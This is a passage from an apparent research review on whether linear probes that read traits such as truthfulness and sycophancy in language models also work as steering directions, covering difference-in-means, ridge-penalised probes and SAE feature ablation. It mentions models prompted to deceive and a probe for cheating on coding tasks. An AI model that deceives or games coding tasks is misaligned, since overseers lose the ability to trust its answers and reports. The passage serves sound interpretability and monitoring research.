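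Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference in means between text ending in a likely word and text ending in an unlikely one, using text unrelated to facts. Steering the 13B model along this direction scored 0.70 and 0.54, although the direction classified truth poorly on several datasets. They suggest that steering worked because the true statements in their test were also likely. A strong steering effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended trait.

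### What this means for maps of layers

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in three models for two traits, with six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for steering were closer to Δμ than the best directions for reading were. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering along Δμ had no useful effect. The rule allowed the two sets of best directions to overlap, but in 55 cases they didn't.

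These 59 confirmations are not independent, since they come from three models and neighbouring layers have similar activations. In some cases, the steering effects were also too small to compare well. For truthfulness in Gemma, the effect of Δμ was below 0.05 from layer 27 onwards, compared with 0.56 at layer 21. Still, the pattern is unlikely to be specific to the one layer used in the main experiment.

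The sweep also shows that the direction can matter much more than the layer. The best probe's AUROC was nearly flat from about three eighths of the network's depth onwards, but at layer 21 of Gemma, changing only the direction lowered the AUROC for truthfulness from 0.968 to 0.596.

A map of layers made using only one kind of direction can therefore mislead. The table shows the steering effect on truthfulness in Qwen. For the last column, the researchers chose the best of the six directions on one set of questions and measured its effect on a different set.

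| Layer | Steering along Δμ | Steering along the chosen direction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.590 | 0.647 |
| 16 | 0.569 | 0.595 |
| 18 | 0.298 | 0.426 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.302 |
| 24 | 0.093 | 0.216 |

Both columns peak at layer 14, but between layers 14 and 20 the effect falls by 79% along Δμ and by only 53% along the chosen direction. Someone who steered only along Δμ might conclude that layer 20 hardly matters to truthfulness. In Llama and Gemma, the choice of direction also didn't change the peak layer, so a map based on Δμ may place the peak correctly but understate the range of effective layers. Comparing layers is also less reliable here because Sadeghi and Becker set the permitted side effect separately for each layer. In Llama, it was about 15 times as large at layer 28 as at layer 4.

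Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers using only the difference in means, which they acknowledge mildly favours it in later comparisons. For sycophancy, a direction from a form of logistic regression steered better than the difference in means, so using another direction might have led them to choose different layers. A map based only on probe directions could miss layers where the difference in means works, as in Bigelow and colleagues' single-layer tests.

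### Why very flexible probes steer badly

A probe can also tilt towards directions in which activations hardly vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this with probes that predict a number instead of a label. Their probes used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

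where λ is the size of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the target of 0.5. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and, by accident, a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the accidental component dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues trained such probes on layer 8 of Llama 2 7B to predict the birth years of 8,000 people. They then copied the part of one person's activation that lay along the probe direction into another person's activation, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalty it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got by training a direction on the results of interventions.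 Larger penalties made the intervention less accurate.

This supports Sadeghi and Becker's result from a different task, since for a two-valued label a very large penalty turns a ridge probe towards the difference in means. But an ordinary test would have revealed the unpenalised probe's weakness, since in a separate check on Llama its error was 0.05 on the training examples and 0.38 on new ones. A result from a small transformer trained on sequences with a known hidden state is more worrying, because the unpenalised probe was more accurate on new examples too, yet steering with it had almost no effect.

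### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They reused Long and colleagues' true-or-false task, giving Gemma 2 9B the deceptive prompt. At layer 20 of 42, their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They ranked the 16,384 SAE features at that layer by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe. They also ranked them by output sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change in the feature's activation would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200. Two random lists of 100 would share less than one feature on average, so the rankings are related, but most of their top features differ.

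Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The 27% came from removing 54 shared features, while removing 16 changed 13%. The gap narrowed further when the researchers chose the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half, with shared features changing 12.2% of the answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The table compares removing further sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs, with removing the whole probe direction.

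| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the highest output sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The changes did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the answer towards "False" whether or not the statement is true. The features influence the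 answer, but there is no sign that they control the decision to deceive.

The second row of the table is the most favourable to probes. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment multiplied by its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Ranking by alignment alone puts the first feature ahead, although removing it would hardly change the score. Only three of the 16 features that contributed most were also among the 16 most aligned.

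Much of the weak result for probe-aligned features therefore comes from the ranking method rather than the probe. The features with the highest output sensitivity did no better by themselves, so the 12% overlap is between two lists that each do a poor job of identifying what the model uses. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found a similar split with other measures. Features that track patterns in the input rarely had a clear effect on the output, and discarding features with weak output effects made steering two to three times as effective.

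Tiwari and colleagues examined one layer in detail, partly because a suitable SAE was available there. Every answer was a single word, counted as coherent if it was "True" or "False", so the results give little evidence about how the same ablation would affect a longer reply. The SAE also had a reconstruction error of about 21%. The problem was much worse for a probe for cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3 8B. Only 26% of that probe's score survived in the SAE's reconstruction, so removing features could not test most of what the probe measured.

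In both studies, probes still help find directions to steer. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, far above the near-0 value expected of unrelated directions. Tiwari and colleagues used the probe's score to find 16 features that had almost the same effect as the probe's whole direction. Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting probes with several penalties and choosing among them by the effect of an intervention. Researchers could do the same at every layer, choosing the direction on one set of examples and measuring its effect on another. A map of layers would then depend less on one type of direction.
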